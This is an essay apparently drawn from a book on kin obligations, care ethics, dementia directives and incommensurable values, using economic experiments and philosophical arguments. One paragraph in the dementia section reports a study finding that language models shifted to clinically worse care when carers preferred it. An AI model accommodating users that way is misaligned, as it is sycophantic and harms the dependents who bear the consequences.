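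Evolution may have given people a rule of thumb for recognizing kin that is usually right but sometimes wrong. Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides reported in 2007 that people did more for a sibling if they had seen their mother caring for that sibling as a baby or, if they hadn't seen this, if they had lived with the sibling for longer in childhood. An adopted brother could trigger the same response. So could living in the same house, which made Malinowski's Mailu brothers readier to help each other.

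None of this makes Hamilton's rule anyone's reason for helping. In 1976 Sahlins mocked the theory because many peoples have no words for fractions and so could hardly calculate that a cousin counts for an eighth. Richard Dawkins replied that a snail grows a shell in a logarithmic spiral without using tables of logarithms. Dawkins was right about the mechanism, but his reply also shows how little of the theory is about motives. Suppose the woman learns from a genetic test that the hospital switched her brother at birth. Helping him never had a genetic benefit, but she would probably keep sending the money, and she would be puzzled by anyone who thought the test settled whether she should.

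### Can an unchosen tie give someone a duty?

Evolution might explain why people feel obligated to their siblings without showing that they are. Philosophers who defend special obligations, the duties people owe to some individuals and not to everyone, often begin with a case that Bernard Williams discussed in *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976). A man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. He might reason that she is his wife and that morality permits a man to save his wife in such situations. Williams objected that this gives him "one thought too many", since his wife would hope that the thought of her was enough to move him to save her.

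The example is about motive and does not prove that he has a duty. Samuel Scheffler's *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997) offers more of an argument. Scheffler argues that valuing a relationship for its own sake, and not just for its benefits, partly means seeing the other person's needs as reasons to act in ways that a stranger's needs would not be. If the woman has good reason to value her relationship with her brother in this way, she has special responsibilities to him. Niko Kolodny's *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) helps to explain why nobody can take his place. If her reason for loving him is the history they share, it does not apply to a stranger who has the same sense of humour and greater need but no such history with her.

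A utility function can give a woman's brother more weight than a stranger. If his weight is ten times as large, she sends him money unless it would do a stranger more than ten times as much good. This may match what she does quite well. But if the stranger gets the money, the function treats her brother's loss only as outweighed by the stranger's larger gain, whereas she would think she had left an obligation to him unmet and owed him a call.

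Voluntarists object to the whole approach because special responsibilities are burdens, and a person should not have to bear a burden for years because of a tie she never agreed to. By this argument, the woman owes her brother money only if she has promised it or has freely taken on the role of provider. The usual answer is that everyone already has some duties they did not choose, such as the duty to pull a drowning child out of a pond, and that even promises bind only because of a rule nobody chose. A voluntarist can accept both points and still object to the size of the burden, since rescuing the child takes ten minutes and the woman has so far supported her brother for six years, at a cost of 21,600 dollars.

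Scheffler's account deals with part of this, because it covers only relationships that a person has reason to value, so a brother who used to beat her may have no claim on her. It is much less helpful in determining how large a legitimate claim can grow. The voluntarist seems wrong that unchosen ties can never bind, but has a stronger case for wanting a limit and a way out. The people in the next experiment appear to have been looking for one or the other.

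### Hiding money in rural Kenya

*Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?* (Jakiela and Ozier, 2016) describes an investment game to which researchers invited adults in 26 farming villages in western Kenya, with about 80 people at each session. (The title plays on a result from the economist Gary Becker's model of the family.) Each player privately received either 80 or 180 Kenyan shillings, and everyone knew that half of the players had received the larger sum. A day's unskilled work paid about 100 shillings.

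Players divided their coins between a savings cup, where the money was safe, and a business cup, where a coin toss decided whether they got back five times their money or nothing. Some players could keep everything private. Others had to announce to the whole room how much they had put in the business cup and whether they had won. A third group had to make the same announcement unless they paid a fee of between 10 and 60 shillings.

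Nobody announced savings, so a woman with 180 shillings could pass for someone with 80 by investing no more than 80. But each shilling in the business cup returned 2.5 on average, so cutting her investment from 100 to 80 reduced her expected payout from 330 shillings to 300.

Jakiela and Ozier found that women with the larger sum were about 10 percentage points more likely to invest 80 or less when others would hear about their investment. The difference was 42 points among women with close relatives in the room, and much smaller and not statistically significant among women without relatives there. Having a husband present made no detectable difference. Men's investments did not change in this way, although men were about as willing as women to pay the fee. Of the 627 people who had to choose and could afford the fee, 190 paid it, giving up an average of 15% of their earnings.

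Jakiela and Ozier used these choices to estimate a "kin tax", the share of visible income that players behaved as if they would have to hand over. It was about 4% for women with no relatives present and 8% for women with relatives present. The estimate for men was between 2% and 3% and only marginally significant.

It is hard to explain why people would pay 15% to escape a 4% tax. The statistical model explains this by treating much of the decision to pay as random, just as a Boltzmann model treats wavering as noise. The 4% is also an average, so a minority could be under heavy pressure. *Kinship Taxation as an Impediment to Growth* (Squires, 2024) supports this possibility with an experiment on 361 Kenyan entrepreneurs, a third of whom faced enough pressure to distort their decisions. The tax in that experiment was higher for men, so the Kenyan evidence does not show that only women have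 reason to hide income.

The design rules out some other explanations. Shy players could let a researcher make the announcement for them, and people with little to conceal were not especially willing to pay. It is less certain that the pressure came from kin. Players announced their results to neighbours as well as relatives, and the researchers randomised who had to announce but not who had relatives in the room. "Close kin" also included in-laws. Wives in these villages usually move to their husband's community, and only 12% of the women lived in the same village as their mother, compared with 50% of the men. Many of the relatives women were hiding money from were probably their husbands', and Hamilton's rule applies to those relatives only through the women's children.

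### Two readings of the hidden shillings

An economist could conclude that these women do not value the duty to share, because they give when relatives are watching but will pay to avoid giving when they can. If people reveal their preferences when they are free to choose, the women's private choices show what they prefer, and their public generosity is a response to threats.

Alternatively, the women may accept the duty but find it heavy, just as people who think taxes are fair still put money in tax-free accounts. A woman may want to hide what she has because she believes her sister-in-law would have a claim on it if it were known. Tsab's snuff tin raised the same question among the Haiǁom, but he paid nothing to keep his tobacco out of sight.

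The kin tax cannot distinguish between these readings. In Jakiela and Ozier's model, a player's utility depends only on the money she keeps, so money that reaches a relative adds nothing to it. A woman who resents every shilling she gives and one who would willingly give half as much if people stopped asking for the rest could both end up with a tax of 8%.

Changes in circumstances might tell the readings apart:

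| What researchers could change | If people share only under pressure | If they accept the duty but find it heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Let people hide a windfall completely, then see what they pass on | Nothing | Less than they would have given openly, but something |
| Make the relative's need more serious | They hide at least as much | They hide less |
| Have an outsider meet the need | They are glad to be rid of it | Some still want to contribute |
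| Offer to end all such claims in the family | They accept | They refuse, or ask for a limit |

These tests have weaknesses. Someone who cares only about being able to ask for help later would also refuse the last offer. And a person who shares a hidden windfall may do so out of fondness for the recipient, so researchers should include relatives whom the giver dislikes.

*Income hiding and informal redistribution* (Boltz, Marazyan and Villar, 2019) comes close to the first test. In urban Senegal, people who got the chance to hide their winnings from an experiment reduced the share they passed on to kin by 26%, which would turn a share of 20% into about 15%. They spent more on their own health and other personal needs. Pressure clearly accounted for some of their giving, but most of the giving continued, which is difficult to explain if they gave only because relatives could see the money.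 It may have continued partly because relatives kept asking for other reasons, so the result does not prove that the givers felt obliged.

*The Social Tax* (Carranza, Donald and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 474 cashew workers in Côte d'Ivoire, nearly all women, who earned a fixed rate for each kilo of nuts they peeled. They typically gave between a quarter and a third of their income to people outside their households, mostly relatives. One said that since she started at the factory, "almost everyone calls me to ask me for money". The researchers offered some of the workers a private savings account that stayed locked for up to nine months. Over the following months, workers who were offered the account earned 9.4% more than the others, mainly because they came to work more often, and they did not give less away.

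The steady transfers are no evidence of what the workers wanted, so they do not show that the workers valued the giving and wanted to keep only their extra earnings. Carranza and colleagues designed the account so that relatives would not lose out. It accepted only earnings above a threshold, which had to be at least as high as the worker's previous average, so she still took her usual pay home in cash, and relatives could ask for it.

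The thresholds workers chose are more suggestive, because a worker who wanted to lock away as much as possible would have picked the lowest one allowed. Only 15% of those who took an account chose a threshold near the minimum, and the median was 155% of previous earnings. Workers may have wanted the cash for themselves, but most were not trying to put every extra franc out of their families' reach.

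In a second experiment, Carranza and colleagues offered some workers the same kind of account, except that the bank would text people each worker knew to tell them that she had savings and could soon withdraw them. Take-up was 60% for the private account and 14% for this one, and almost everyone who turned it down expected more requests for money. Yet 88% of a group of former savers agreed to a text about an account that had already ended, when they could plausibly say that the money was gone. The workers' objection was therefore to having to refuse someone while they had cash. The local rule seems to allow people to have no money to hand, and even to arrange not to have any, but not to refuse a request when they do have it.

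McNeill and Pierotti (2023), in *Reason-giving for resistance obfuscation, justification and earmarking in resisting informal financial assistance*, found that West African factory workers resisted requests for financial help by giving reasons that others would accept as legitimate, or by hiding the fact that they were refusing. They could also protect money by setting it aside for a purpose. A person who gives an excuse treats the request as something that needs an answer. She may do so out of prudence, but even then she has learned which reasons others accept.

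This evidence makes the second reading more plausible for many of these people, though they accept a smaller duty than their relatives would like. It also suggests that these people disagree with each other. The Ivorian workers wanted to avoid many requests but not all, and transfers to acquaintances especially frustrated them. Nobody seems to have run the second and fourth tests in the table, so an adviser who treats hidden money as proof that a client rejects her family's claims is still guessing.

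### Who pays for kin duty

The hiding is a sign that pressure to share has real costs. Jakiela and Ozier simulated an economy in which relatives could claim part of a business's income. An 8% kin tax reduced the proportion of women who started a business from 60% to 44%, averaged over a range of possible returns. For the most profitable businesses, the proportion fell only from 98% to 97%. The real villages where people hid more had less wealth and lower wages. Pressure to share may have kept those villages poorer, or poverty may have made sharing more necessary.

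Estimates from Côte d'Ivoire vary far more. The extra work implies a social tax of about 9% if workers respond strongly to pay and about 40% if they respond weakly, and Carranza and colleagues do not know which is true. In either case, relatives bear some of the cost too, because a worker who stays home has less to give them.

Women's share of the burden depends partly on where they live after marriage. A wife who lives among her husband's relatives may face many claims and have few relatives of her own to turn to. Lowes (2018), in *Matrilineal Kinship and Spousal Cooperation*, notes that in societies that trace descent through women, wives get more support from their own kin and husbands have less authority over them. The same duty to help relatives can therefore protect or burden a woman, depending on where she lives.

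Obligations to kin can also harm people outside the family. An official who gives a clinic job to a cousin over a better nurse helps kin but harms the nurse and her would-be patients. In the *Analects*, a duke praises a man who testified that his own father had stolen a sheep, and Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers and sons cover for each other. Covering for the thief could leave the sheep's owner without redress. Scheffler discusses a broader complaint, that special obligations give extra help to people who already have valuable relationships. Even a dutiful family may be able to give very little help if all its members are poor.

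### Money sent home

Remittances, the money and goods that migrants send home, raise the same question about motive. Lisa Cliggett found that migrants in Zambian towns sent home small and irregular gifts, more often goods than cash. They did this to keep up relationships they might need if they returned in old age, a motive that an exchange model can explain. But Lillian Trager found that some Nigerian migrants felt obliged to keep up ties with their home towns even though they never wanted to live there again. Some Pacific migrants in New Zealand have gone without food to keep sending money.

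Economists have tried to separate the motives by looking at who receives most. If migrants respond only to need, richer households should get less. Robert Lucas and Oded Stark found in 1985 that richer households in Botswana did not get less, which suggests that some migrants were also protecting an inheritance or repaying their schooling. For the woman abroad, the corresponding test is whether she sends less once her brother has a job. If she still sends 300 dollars, she may be repaying a debt, buying goodwill, or doing what she thinks a sister does, and telling these motives apart would take further tests.

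In the meantime, she could try something like the Ivorian account. Suppose the hospital raises her pay by 100 dollars a month, and the whole raise goes into an account that her family does not know about. Her brother still gets his 300 dollars, and she saves 200 a month instead of 100, so she reaches her 19,200 dollars in eight years instead of sixteen. Many people would accept that arrangement at once, but others would feel that they were lying to their brother every month for eight years. We cannot tell from her past transfers which group she belongs to.

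## Care for people who depend on us

Money sent home can pay for a mother's medicine, but someone still has to notice when she stops taking it. Care means paying attention to what another person needs and responding to it. Since the 1980s, care ethicists, a group of philosophers and social scientists, have argued that moral theory neglects this work because it pictures people as independent adults who make choices and agreements.

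A nurse who chats warmly with a patient but forgets to check his dressing has been kind without caring well, though people often use "care" to mean kindness. Care differs from service because a waiter brings what the customer orders, while a carer may have to respond to a need nobody has mentioned. It also differs from kin duty, since nurses look after strangers, and the woman's brother could owe his mother care while leaving all of it to his wife.

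The political theorist Joan Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, divides care into four phases, which she worked out with Berenice Fisher:

| Phase | What it involves | In the mother's case | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Recognising a need | Her daughter hears on the phone that she has lost weight | She says she is fine, and everyone believes her |
| Caring for | Taking responsibility for meeting the need | The daughter pays for food, and the brother promises that she will eat | Each of them assumes that the other is dealing with it |
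| Care giving | Doing the work | The brother's wife cooks and helps her to eat | The wife has a job and three children |
| Care receiving | Finding out how well the care met the need | She eats, or pushes the plate away because her teeth hurt | Nobody asks why the plate comes back full |

The woman abroad can do the first two phases by phone and bank transfer, but she must leave the third to others. Tronto also notes that "care giver" and "care receiver" are familiar terms, but there is no common name for people who notice needs and take responsibility for them. That makes it easy to blame the brother's wife for a failure that began with someone else.

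In *Caring* (1984), Nel Noddings argued that a carer gives the other person her full attention and, for a time, works towards that person's ends instead of her own. The person cared for contributes by responding, as when a baby settles or a sick man relaxes, and Noddings thought a caring relation was incomplete without that response.

A mother uses her baby's smile to judge whether her care is working, and if the baby stops smiling, she takes its temperature. An exchange theorist might say that she is trading attention for smiles, but people in an exchange give less when the returns stop. Noddings's account fits less well with the care of a patient in a coma, who can't respond at all but whom nurses still turn every few hours to prevent bedsores.

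Eva Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) draws partly on life with her daughter, who has severe cognitive disabilities. Kittay argues that everyone begins life wholly dependent and many people become so again, and that whoever looks after them becomes dependent too. Someone who feeds and washes another person all day can't compete for jobs on equal terms, so she needs an income from elsewhere. Kittay's model for supporting carers is the doula, who looks after a new mother while the mother looks after the baby. The baby repays neither of them, and Kittay concludes that society owes carers support.

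### Bargaining with someone who cannot walk away

Economists often model cooperation, including within families, as a bargain. In John Nash's 1950 solution, each side's share depends on its fallback, meaning what it would get if the talks failed. When the two sides are dividing money and value each dollar equally, each gets its fallback plus half the gain from cooperating.

Suppose two sisters-in-law run a food stall that earns 100 dollars a week. Alone, one could earn 40 and the other 20, so working together adds 40 dollars. They split that gain equally and take home 60 and 40. Then the second woman hurts her back. She can still serve customers, so the stall still earns 100, but she could no longer run one by herself. Because she would now earn nothing alone, the gain from working together rises to 60 dollars. Splitting it equally gives the first woman 70 and the second 30, even though the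 second needs more than before.

The result is worse for the frail mother. A carer who has 40 dollars a week and spends 20 on the mother is left with 20. The mother gains a great deal but has nothing to offer in return, so any agreement to provide care leaves the carer below her fallback of 40 dollars. The model predicts that the carer will walk away, which the mother can't do. David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* (1986) derives moral duties from mutually beneficial bargains, accepted that such duties don't extend to people who can contribute nothing.

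A defender can count the carer's concern for the mother as part of the carer's utility, which makes care worth giving. But then the concern explains the care, and the bargain adds little. A better defence treats care as insurance. Healthy adults could agree in advance to look after whichever of them became helpless. This would cover a man who has a stroke at sixty, but not a child with a severe brain injury from birth, who was never in a position to join. The bargainers could include her if they had to agree without knowing who they would turn out to be, a device that John Rawls made famous. But this condition builds in the impartial concern that the bargain was supposed to explain. Kittay also objects that Rawls still pictured the parties as cooperating fully throughout their lives.

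Preference models can easily represent a parent who ranks a baby's welfare first. The baby is harder to represent, because it prefers milk to hunger but has no view on vaccination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the law uses two standards for people who can't decide for themselves. Substituted judgment means choosing what the patient would have chosen, and best interests means choosing what would be good for the patient. Substituted judgment can't be applied to infants or people with the most severe brain damage, because they have no point of view on the decision to reconstruct.

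### Mr Zomer's notebook

Most patients do have views, and much of modern health care tries to respect them by offering a choice. In *The Logic of Care*, Annemarie Mol (2008) questions whether this makes care better. She sat in on consultations at the diabetes clinic of a Dutch university hospital and interviewed patients and staff. She contrasts two patterns of thought. In the "logic of choice", a professional sets out the facts, the patient weighs them and decides, and the professional carries out the decision. In the "logic of care", patients and professionals try something, see what happens, adjust it and try again.

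One of her patients, Mr Zomer, learns that keeping his blood sugar within tighter limits would lower his risk of damage to his eyes, arteries and nerves. He agrees to prick his finger and measure his blood sugar five times on one working day each week. At the next visit his notebook is almost empty.

In Mol's account, Mr Zomer has diabetes and builds roads. He doesn't like to prick himself to measure his blood sugar in front of his workmates. The only private place is a dirty mobile toilet some distance away, and if he went there five times a day, they would accuse him of dodging work. An observer who relied on revealed preference would conclude from his missed measurements that he cares less about his eyes than about the bother of measuring. Staff at the clinic ask what went wrong, and the nurse suggests one measurement a day on five days.

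An economist can fairly say that Mr Zomer preferred an empty notebook to five trips to that toilet, and that the nurse offered him a better option. A utility function can represent this afterwards, but nobody could have inferred it from the notebook. An adviser who acted on the obvious inference would have dropped the plan.

Mol also argues that the aims of treatment change along the way. When only laboratories could measure blood sugar, doctors were content if it was below 10 millimoles per litre before breakfast. Pocket monitors let many patients aim to stay below 10 all day. This goal led to more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, so patients began using the monitors to catch those too. For Mol, a good target is one that a patient can reach without spoiling too much of the rest of their life, and finding it is part of the treatment.

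Here the economist has a stronger reply, since a blood sugar target is a means to a long and comfortable life, and people can revise their means without changing what they value. Some of Mol's own cases also involve a real choice. Dirk Gevaert keeps his blood sugar high to avoid becoming faint while driving to clients, which puts his eyesight at risk. If he can't find a compromise, he has to decide whether driving safely or protecting his eyesight matters more.

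Mol says that she separated good care from the neglect and errors that surround it in real clinics. Her book is therefore good evidence about what careful nurses and doctors try to do, but it doesn't measure how often they succeed or whether their patients live longer.

### Dementia and the choice of self

Dementia is a harder test than the case of Mr Zomer, who could explain his empty notebook. A patient with dementia may have wishes that conflict with her earlier ones, and she may be unable to say which should count.

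The standard example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any serious illness she got after developing dementia. Suppose she now gets pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

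Dworkin would follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes her life good. A critical interest doesn't depend on her feeling the benefit. For example, a sailor who loves his boat has an interest in its survival, and it makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even after he dies. On this view, Margo's interest in not ending her life with dementia is still hers even though she has forgotten it.

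Rebecca Dresser, also a legal scholar, would treat her. A decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so it should serve the woman as she is now. Dresser also questioned whether someone whose psychology has changed so much is still the person who signed.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska would ask what Margo can still value. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them, and Alzheimer's can destroy the second first. A patient may no longer care about independence but still care deeply about her family, even if she is too confused to arrange a visit. Jaworska thinks such a patient's present values should guide the decision and other people should help her act on them.

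Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, defend the earlier self against the objection that people adapt. They argue that someone who comes to enjoy life in a wheelchair has reconsidered what matters to her, while someone with severe dementia can't reconsider and so has never withdrawn her earlier values. This is a good reply where the dementia is severe, but it doesn't apply to Jaworska's patient, who still has values of her own.

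A preference model can include both selves. Suppose that refusing the antibiotics is worth 10 units to the earlier Margo and costs the present Margo 6, and let *w* be the weight on the earlier one. The total value of refusing is then

10*w* − 6(1 − *w*)

This is positive if *w* is above 0.375, and below that the doctors should treat her. Even with perfect data on each self's preferences and a common scale for comparing them, the model would still need a value for *w*. Asking Margo before her illness gives her earlier self's answer, and asking her now gives her present self's. A public survey would produce one, but only after someone had decided that the public's preferences should settle the matter. We therefore can't make the first decision about whose preferences count by collecting more preference data.

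In 2012, a Dutch woman whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel was diagnosed with dementia. She then asked in writing for euthanasia if the disease left her unable to live at home with her husband. She later updated the request to say that she wanted it "when I deem the time is right". In 2016, in a nursing home, she told staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. Yet her doctor asked her three times whether she wanted help to die, and Mrs Cornel never said yes. Once she replied that this would be going too far. The doctor followed the written request and ended her life without telling her. A court acquitted the doctor, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 2020.

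Mrs Cornel stated many preferences, but counting them would be absurd because the case depends on which of her statements had authority. Wijsbek and Nys argue that she no longer understood what euthanasia was, so her answers could neither confirm nor cancel her request. They also think she was suffering so badly that her earlier wishes and her present welfare both supported euthanasia. They nonetheless sympathise with people who are appalled at the killing of a conscious woman who didn't know it was about to happen.

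Better prediction would not settle whether a patient's earlier or later preferences should count. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a plan to train a language model on a patient's own writings and records to predict which treatment she would choose. An early prototype of a similar system, built by another team, was right up to 70.6% of the time, at least as good as typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. But the proposed model is meant to predict the preferences patients held when they were last autonomous, so its designers have chosen the earlier preferences before training starts. According to Walsh, in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, most philosophers favour the earlier preferences, while clinicians tend to give weight to the later ones. A system trained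 on clinicians' decisions might therefore recommend the antibiotics for Margo, while one trained on her old letters would recommend against them.

A similar choice arises when a carer asks an AI system for advice about someone else. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested language models on 450 cases involving old people, children and animals. The models switched to inappropriate care much more often when the user preferred a clinically worse option than through ordinary drift in the conversation. Overall, it made little difference whether the patient or the carer had expressed the preference. A model that simply accommodates the user fails to account for the fact that a carer who turns down treatment imposes the consequences on someone else, whereas a patient bears them herself.

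### Paid care

The strongest objection to drawing a sharp line between care and the market is that people buy and sell care every day. The woman abroad works in a hospital where nurses look after strangers for wages, and it would be insulting to tell them that they don't really care.

The sociologist Viviana Zelizer argued in *The Purchase of Intimacy* (2005) that money and intimacy often mix, and that people work hard to find a form of payment that suits each relationship. An allowance, a gift and a wage can be the same sum and mean different things. The woman might happily make up her brother's lost pay if he gives up two days' work a week to sit with their mother. The contract for hours at the bedside could still offend them both, even though it would transfer the same 300 dollars.

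In *The Invisible Heart* (2001) and in work with Julie Nelson, the economist Nancy Folbre likewise rejected the idea that people must provide care either for love or for money. Payment can sometimes weaken other motives, but it can also let someone who loves the work afford to do it. Folbre described care workers as "prisoners of love" because they become attached to the people they look after. A nurse who can't bear to leave her patients has no good alternative if her employer refuses her a rise, and the employer can take advantage of that. The bargaining model therefore explains the nurse's wages fairly well, although it failed for the mother.

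Mol agrees that people can buy kindness and attention in a market. She objects that a seller has to specify what the buyer will get, whereas nobody can say in advance what a chronic illness will require. A monthly fee for a nurse on call would come close to solving this problem, though the contract would still have to state what the fee covers.

Tronto accepts that paid care need not be alienating, but argues that markets work best when buyers are well informed and able to choose, and people who need care are often neither. Competition may also show that one nursing home is better than another without showing that either is good enough. The objection therefore succeeds against drawing a line between paid and unpaid care. An exchange model can explain why a nurse comes to work and what she earns, but she still has to look at the patient to know what to do.

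### When carers override preferences

If care responds to needs, and carers judge what those needs are, carers may overrule people who are able to decide for themselves. Disabled activists have pressed this objection since the 1970s. Many of them found the logic of choice liberating, and would rather hire an assistant they can instruct and dismiss than receive "care" from someone who thinks they know best.

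Care ethicists take the danger of paternalism seriously. Tronto names it as one of the two main risks of care, along with parochialism, or favouring those who are close to you. The fourth phase of care partly addresses this danger, because care isn't complete until the carer has paid attention to how the recipient responds. Tronto also wants institutions to set aside time and space for people, including care receivers, to argue about needs. One of her examples is a frail woman who refuses to move into assisted living because she would have to give up her dog. Overruling her would be paternalistic, but leaving her alone at home because she said no might be neglect. A carer who asks why she refuses can learn about the dog and look for a place that takes pets.

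Mol tells a similar story about a psychiatric patient who won't get out of bed. Several ethicists thought he should be free to stay there. A retired professor of psychotherapy said that, with enough staff, he would send a nurse to sit with the patient and ask why.

Asking removes many apparent conflicts, but not all. The man may explain himself clearly and still refuse to get up. Someone then has to decide whether his refusal is final. Tronto concedes that committing to discussion doesn't guarantee that it will work, and some of the people most at risk can't take part in it. For a competent adult, the activists seem right that the refusal should normally stand. In dementia, each side can accuse the other of paternalism. Dworkin thought it paternalistic to put a patient's comfort above the values she had chosen, but a nurse who withholds antibiotics from a cheerful Margo also overrides her.

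### Do values exist before care?

Everyone in these disputes assumes that a person has values, even if they disagree about which ones count. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that people form their values by looking after things, putting their concerns into words and making commitments, rather than starting with fixed values that only need to be elicited.

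Suppose the woman goes home for three months to nurse her mother. She may come to care much less about the house, or much more. A preference model could record one ranking before the trip and another after. But if an AI system had arranged such good care that she never needed to go, she might never have formed the second ranking. Rousse worries that systems that remove every difficulty will also remove the occasions on which people find out what matters to them.

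Rousse's argument is philosophical, with no experiment to show how often this happens. It is plausible for parents and nurses, who often say that the work changed them, but less plausible for a dislike of pain, which people don't need to learn by caring for someone. Rousse also accepts that caring in this broad sense is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their business. After three months at the bedside, the woman might be devoted to her mother, or convinced that her brother should have done his share years ago. Having learned this by caring wouldn't settle whether she was right.

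## Trade-offs people refuse, and what a price does to an obligation

Suppose the woman takes three months' unpaid leave to nurse her mother. With one month left, the hospital abroad is short of cleaners and offers her 2,000 dollars to come back at once. She says she can't put a price on a month with her mother.

She may mean that she can't rank the two options, and still couldn't if the hospital offered 2,050. She may mean that her mother comes first, whatever the sum. Or she may think that a daughter shouldn't weigh her mother against money at all, and so find the offer insulting.

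Two values are commensurable if people can measure them on one scale, so that a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other. She could be denying commensurability in different ways, and a model that can handle one may fail on another.

### Options that people cannot rank

During the Second World War, a student asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to join the Free French forces or stay with his mother, who depended on him. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses this case to explain incommensurable options, where neither option is better than the other and the two are not equally good. Someone who faces such options has incomplete preferences, which violate the completeness axiom of utility theory.

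When neither of two options is better, philosophers use the small-improvement test to tell whether they are equal. The woman would rather have 2,050 dollars than 2,000. If going back for 2,000 were as good as staying, going back for 2,050 would be better than staying. So if she is still torn at 2,050, the original options were not equal.

She might just be unsure what her mother needs. Wang replies that the student could know exactly how much he would add to the war effort and how miserable his mother would be, and still find the choice hard. A minority of philosophers think there is always a right ranking and that people in this position have failed to find it. The test can't rule out this view, because someone who doesn't know which option is better would also be unmoved by 50 dollars.

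A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences if one option counts as better only when every function ranks it higher. Suppose the month at home is worth 1,500 dollars on one reasonable weighting and 4,000 on another. Staying is better on both if the hospital offers 1,000 dollars, and going is better on both if it offers 5,000. At 2,000 the two functions rank the options differently, and they still do at 2,050. On this account, people can be unable to compare two options at some prices and still have a clear preference at others.

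### The money pump

The best-known argument for complete preferences is that people without them can be exploited. The argument is easiest to see with circular preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap and can go on paying until she has nothing left.

Incomplete preferences seem to allow a smaller version of this. Say the woman has accepted the offer of 2,050 dollars. The hospital lets her swap it for the month at home, and since she doesn't prefer the money, she may agree. It then offers her 2,000 dollars to come back, and she may agree to that too. She now has 50 dollars less than she started with and nothing in return.

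But her preferences permit these swaps without requiring them. She can avoid the loss by following a rule that she never accepts anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she had given up 2,050 dollars, she would not take 2,000. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has defended a rule of this kind. Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), defends completeness by arguing that a rational choice depends only on what lies ahead, so an offer she has already refused should not matter.

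Thornley's side seems stronger here, especially for obligations, because anyone who keeps a promise or returns a gift already lets the past affect what she does. The possible loss is also limited. The hospital can repeat the trick to lower its offer step by step from 4,000 dollars to 1,500, but below that both functions rank staying at home higher. So she has good reason to remember what she has turned down and doesn't need to invent a ranking she lacks.

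### Absolute priority

If the woman means that her mother comes first however much money is involved, she has a complete ranking of a kind economists call lexicographic. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The daughter who considered her savings only to break ties had such a ranking.

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 why no utility function *u* can represent such a ranking when the amounts can vary continuously. Let *s* be what she sends and *h* what she saves. For every value of *s*, saving a dollar is better than saving nothing, so *u*(*s*, 1) must be higher than *u*(*s*, 0), leaving a gap between them. Any increase in *s*, however small, outweighs any amount of savings, so the gap for a larger *s* must lie entirely above the gap for a smaller one. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each value of *s*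 would need a different fraction. This is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

In practice the problem disappears because money comes in whole cents. If her savings cannot exceed a million dollars, or 100,000,000 cents, the function *u* = 100,000,001*s* + *h*, with both amounts in cents, gives exactly the ranking she wants.

The more serious difficulty is living by such a ranking. Almost everything the daughter does affects her mother's safety a little, including sleeping through the night and going out for milk. If safety has absolute priority, nothing else can count unless two options are equally safe. Many people say that someone they love comes first, but few could mean it in this sense.

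### Reasons that should not count

The philosopher Joseph Raz described a different way a reason can lose its force. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Colin promises his wife that he will base decisions about their son's education only on what is good for the son. Colin badly wants to resign and write a book, and paying for an expensive school would force him to keep his job. His wish to write the book is a real reason against the school, but his promise is a reason not to act on that wish. Raz calls a reason not to act on another reason an exclusionary reason.

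Colin should weigh only the reasons that his promise doesn't exclude. This differs from giving his son absolute priority. If two schools were equally good for the boy, a father with a lexicographic ranking would pick the cheaper one so that he could write his book. Colin has promised not to let the book count, so he can't use it even to break the tie.

Colin may still think about the book as long as he doesn't act on it. Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) goes further and argues that refusing to compare a friendship with money is part of being a friend. Naming even a high price for a friend would therefore fall short of friendship. Raz points out that people who would accept a job that takes them away from their spouse for a month may be indignant if a stranger offers them money for the separation.

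Adding money to one side of a choice is a rough way to find out what a refusal means:

| How the person sees the choice | Formal description | Effect of a small sum | Effect of a very large sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The options are equally good | Equal utility | Settles it | Settles it |
| She can't rank them | Incomplete preferences | None | Usually settles it |
| One value has absolute priority | Lexicographic order | Breaks an exact tie | Breaks an exact tie |
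| Money should not count | Exclusionary reason | None, or offence | None, or greater offence |

### Fiske's four kinds of arithmetic

Fiske's relational models offer one explanation of why people refuse some trades and not others. Fiske links the models to measurement scales, which Favre and Sornette trace to a 1946 classification by the psychologist S. S. Stevens. Each scale allows more arithmetic than the one before.

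| Relational model | Scale | What people can work out | What they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | Categories | She is one of the family | How much of a sister she is |
| Authority ranking | Ranks | The grandfather comes before his son | By how much he comes first |
| Equality matching | Differences | One couple owes the other two evenings of baby-sitting | How many evenings a lift to the airport is worth |
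| Market pricing | Ratios | Eight hours of nursing at 15 dollars an hour cost 120 dollars | |

Fiske compares market pricing, the only model with rates of exchange, to a number system in which any small quantity, added to itself enough times, exceeds any large one. Mathematicians call this the Archimedean property, and a lexicographic order lacks it. If the woman says that no sum of money would make up for the month with her mother, she is rejecting this property.

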